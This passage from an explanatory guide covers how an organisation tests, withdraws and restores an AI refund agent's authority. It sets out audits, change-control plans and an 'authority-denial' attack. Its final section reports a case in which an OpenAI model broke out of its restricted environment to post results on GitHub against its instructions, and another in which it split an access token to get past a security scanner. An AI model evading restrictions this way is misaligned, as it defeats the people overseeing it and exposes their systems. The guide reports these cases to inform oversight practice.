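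Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy allowed live trading to continue with a limit of $5,000. The organisation therefore chooses how much authority to allow when evidence weakens. In other tests, changing a dashboard's colour theme did not change the agent's authority, and the system stopped an order it had approved under an old version from reaching the broker.

These tests show that the prototype follows its own rules, but not that it would prevent losses in a real market. Shajari wrote the framework, the prototype and the tests, and has applied for patents on related methods. The tests did not compare the system with a well-built alternative. The prototype does not include the optional second number, and it controlled the simulated broker. With an outside broker, authority could change after the final check but before the broker accepted the order, and the version number could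 not recall an order already accepted.

The tests also fed each change directly into the system, so they don't measure how long a real organisation would take to notice one. Until someone or something reports a change, the old authority stays in force and its version number still looks current. The system tracks only the dependencies that people have declared. If nobody recorded that the refund test depended on a working connection to the warehouse, a broken connection wouldn't affect the agent's authority. The random audit protects against such omissions because it can detect the resulting failures even when nobody knows their cause.

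### Which changes need new tests

The retailer's grant expires on any change to the agent, its tools or the refund policy. This is a safe default, but retesting everything after each small edit would be a lot of work, and staff might start leaving edits unreported. AWS recommends automated checks for low-risk changes and review by experts and business owners for high-risk ones. It warns that using a single process for all changes either delays minor edits or lets increases in autonomy through without proper review.

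| Change | What to retest | Authority in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a new tool that can move money | Everything | People approve every request |
| A new rule in one clause of the refund policy | Requests that the clause affects | People approve those requests |
| More requests of a kind already tested | Nothing, but reweight the earlier results | Unchanged if the new estimate meets the limit |
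| A new version of the AI judge | The judge's error rates | Unchanged while people continue the audit |
| New colours on the staff dashboard | Nothing | Unchanged |

The main benefit of partial retesting is that the agent can go on deciding requests the change doesn't affect. Retesting only the affected requests doesn't always greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. If the new clause affects one request in ten, the retailer still needs 299 clean cases of that kind, which takes about a week and a half at 200 such requests a week.

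Reweighting works when the mix of requests changes but the failure rate for each kind does not. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of gift returns and 0.2% of other requests. If gift returns rise from 5% of requests to 30% in January, the overall failure rate rises from 0.29% to 0.74%, still below the 1% limit. It would exceed the limit if gift returns made up more than 44% of requests. The retailer can calculate this threshold in advance and send gift returns to employees if the share approaches it. As with disputed requests, it may prefer to exclude gift returns from the start.

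When the agent's instructions change, the retailer can compare the agent's decisions before and after. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a similar check for changes to an organisation's rules. The system runs a fixed set of cases under the old and new rules and lists every decision that differs, so people can inspect them before the new rules take effect.

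Suppose the retailer replays 2,000 requests and the new instructions change 12 decisions. Adjudicators need to judge only those 12, at a cost of $60, because the other decisions are as right or wrong as before. Even if all 12 were new failures, the failure rate in the sample would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. Some of the changes may come from ordinary variation between runs. The comparison covers only decisions, so someone should also read a sample of the agent's replies to customers.

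The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle such rules in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI-based device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

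The retailer could attach a similar plan to its grant. For example, it might let staff add new product names to the agent's instructions if a replay of 2,000 requests changes at most five decisions and adjudicators find no new failures among those decisions. The plan should also state what happens if the test fails, such as restoring the previous version. A change that nobody foresaw, or that gives the agent a new kind of action, would fall outside the plan and require a new grant.

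### Fast withdrawal and slow extension

When an alarm occurs, the retailer doesn't yet know how bad the problem is. If the agent is still failing on only 0.5% of requests, a week of needless suspension loses the retailer $4,500 in net savings. If the rate has risen only to 3%, leaving the agent in place for another week has a net cost of $3,000, which is less than the cost of a needless suspension. But if the rate has risen to 30%, that week costs $84,000. As long as employees can keep up with the work, suspension costs at most the $6,000 a week that the retailer would otherwise save on reviews, but delay can cost many times more.

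Extending authority requires more evidence than withdrawing it. In the sequential test that compared failure rates of 1% and 0.2%, one failure offset the evidence from about 200 correct decisions. A few failures can therefore be a good reason to suspend an agent, but granting it authority requires hundreds of correct decisions. Weber and Taneja let a demoted agent regain its former level only if it meets the original conditions again and a person reauthorises it.

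An organisation can withdraw authority quickly without reacting to every error. If the retailer withdrew authority after a single failure in the weekly audit, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time would cause a false alarm in 39% of weeks, or about 20 a year. Managers might then stop taking alarms seriously, or restore authority each time without investigating the cause. Weber and Taneja base demotion on the rate of corrections over many outputs, so ordinary errors don't move an agent back and forth between levels.

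The retailer can reduce the disruption from false alarms by investigating them quickly. After suspending the agent, it could audit another 400 of the agent's recent decisions. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate would have about two failures among them, and one with a 3% rate about 12. If the retailer kept the suspension only if it found six or more failures, it would make the wrong choice about 2% of the time in either case. Four or five failures could still mean a rate close to the limit, so the retailer should check more cases. It should exclude the original 100 cases from the count because their poor results prompted the investigation.

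At $5 a verdict, the extra audit costs $2,000. If it takes two days, the retailer also loses about $1,300 in savings, so a false alarm costs about $3,300. That is a small expense once every 70 weeks, but 20 false alarms a year would cost $66,000, more than a quarter of what the agent saves in a year.

Frequent alarms may also be deliberate. Shajari describes an "authority-denial" attack, in which someone produces apparently bad evidence so that an agent keeps losing its authority. A fraudster who finds employees easier to deceive than the agent could send the retailer hundreds of false complaints about the agent. The retailer can guard against this by investigating complaints but basing any withdrawal of authority on failures that an adjudicator has confirmed. Shajari also suggests a waiting period before restoring authority, but warns that precautions against needless changes must not delay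 the response to a confirmed critical failure.

### Narrower authority

The retailer can often narrow the agent's authority instead of ending it. It can stop the agent from handling one kind of request, lower the $200 ceiling or require approval for refusals but not payments. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system sends an otherwise automatic action to a person for review if any required evidence is missing, expired or rejected. It does the same with actions that no rule covers, and a prohibition always overrides a permission.

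In tests on 60,000 artificial cases, the system never allowed an action that it should have stopped. On 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, it was more cautious than the two people who judged them. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, came closer to their decisions. Sending uncertain cases to people avoids dangerous approvals but may create a lot of unnecessary review.

To narrow authority correctly, the retailer has to know where the fault lies, and three failures may not show it. If all three involve gift returns, which make up 5% of requests, coincidence is unlikely. But if half of all customers write from a phone, three failures would all come from phone users by chance one time in eight. Someone who compares the failures on dozens of characteristics will almost certainly find one they share. It is safer to return all the agent's work to employees at first, and restore each part as the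 investigation clears it.

The agent may not be at fault at all. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of drift, each of which needs a different response:

- People have changed how they do the work. The agent then needs new examples to learn from.
- The agent has got worse. The organisation should restore the earlier version and review more of its output.
- The evaluation criteria have changed. The organisation should revise the criteria and score its old records again, so that the figures are comparable.

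The retailer can check whether the adjudicators' criteria have changed by mixing 50 cases from an old audit into a new one without telling them. If they now mark previously acceptable decisions as failures, their standard has changed.

### Decisions already under way

When the retailer withdraws the agent's authority, refunds may be at several stages. Requests that the agent hasn't started can go to employees. Refunds that the agent has approved but the payment system hasn't sent should wait until a person checks them. Shajari's version numbers would hold these refunds automatically, but only if every route to a payment includes the version check.

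Half-finished work needs more care. If the agent has told a customer that a refund is coming, blocking the payment breaks a promise. The retailer should give employees a list of such cases and normally honour the refund unless the claim is fraudulent. It should also check for changes the agent started that could leave records inconsistent, such as marking an order as refunded before sending the money.

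The retailer also has to look for failures that have already reached customers. If the failure rate has been 3% for two weeks, about 120 of 4,000 decisions would be failures. Having people check every decision would cost $20,000 at $5 a verdict. The AI judge would flag about 302 decisions, including about 108 of the failures, and people could check all the flagged decisions for about $1,510. The retailer could then pay the valid claims that the agent had refused, although it might not recover money the agent had paid on invalid ones.

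Withdrawal works only if the organisation has prepared for it. AWS warns that teams that never rehearse returning to an earlier version may discover missing permissions or mismatched versions of instructions and tools when they first try it during an incident. The retailer also needs enough trained employees available at short notice to review 2,000 requests a week. If it has moved them all to other jobs, it may keep a failing agent in place to avoid a growing queue of unanswered customers.

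### The evidence needed to restore authority

The steps the retailer must take before restoring authority depend on why it withdrew that authority. After a false alarm, the extra audit of 400 cases may be enough. If the evidence stopped applying because of a temporary condition, such as a broken connection to the warehouse, the retailer can wait for the condition to pass, confirm that nothing else changed, and then restore authority. After a real fault, the retailer has to correct the agent and test the new version.

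The retailer needs fresh cases, as with any final test, and suspension provides them because employees are again reviewing every request. In one week it could run the test that allows up to 12 failures in 2,000 requests, provided adjudicators judge the agent's proposals independently. If the agent passes, the retailer could restore its authority over a random share of requests before extending it to all of them.

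OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to an unreleased model that could work on difficult problems for long periods, after limited internal use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes a case in which researchers told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the instructions for its benchmark called for publication on GitHub, a public site for software projects. The model spent more than an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. ChannelNews' *OpenAI suspend un modèle après plusieurs contournements de ses garde-fous* reports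 another case, in which a security scanner blocked an access token, so the model split the token into pieces and reassembled it while its program was running.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and changed the model to make it less likely to take unwanted actions without permission. The Indian Express adds that further training helped the model remember users' instructions during long tasks. OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. Checking actions one at a time can miss a plan whose steps each look harmless. OpenAI also gave users better ways to watch and interrupt long sessions.

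OpenAI then restored only limited access and continued to monitor it. ChannelNews reports that the company had seen no serious circumvention since. How reassuring this is depends on how often people had used the model. Even 299 independent sessions without an incident would show only that the incident rate was below 1%, assuming the monitor missed nothing. The new tests came from known failures, so they are better evidence that OpenAI had fixed those failures than that the model had no others. Limited access allowed the company to collect more evidence while exposing fewer people and systems to any remaining fault.
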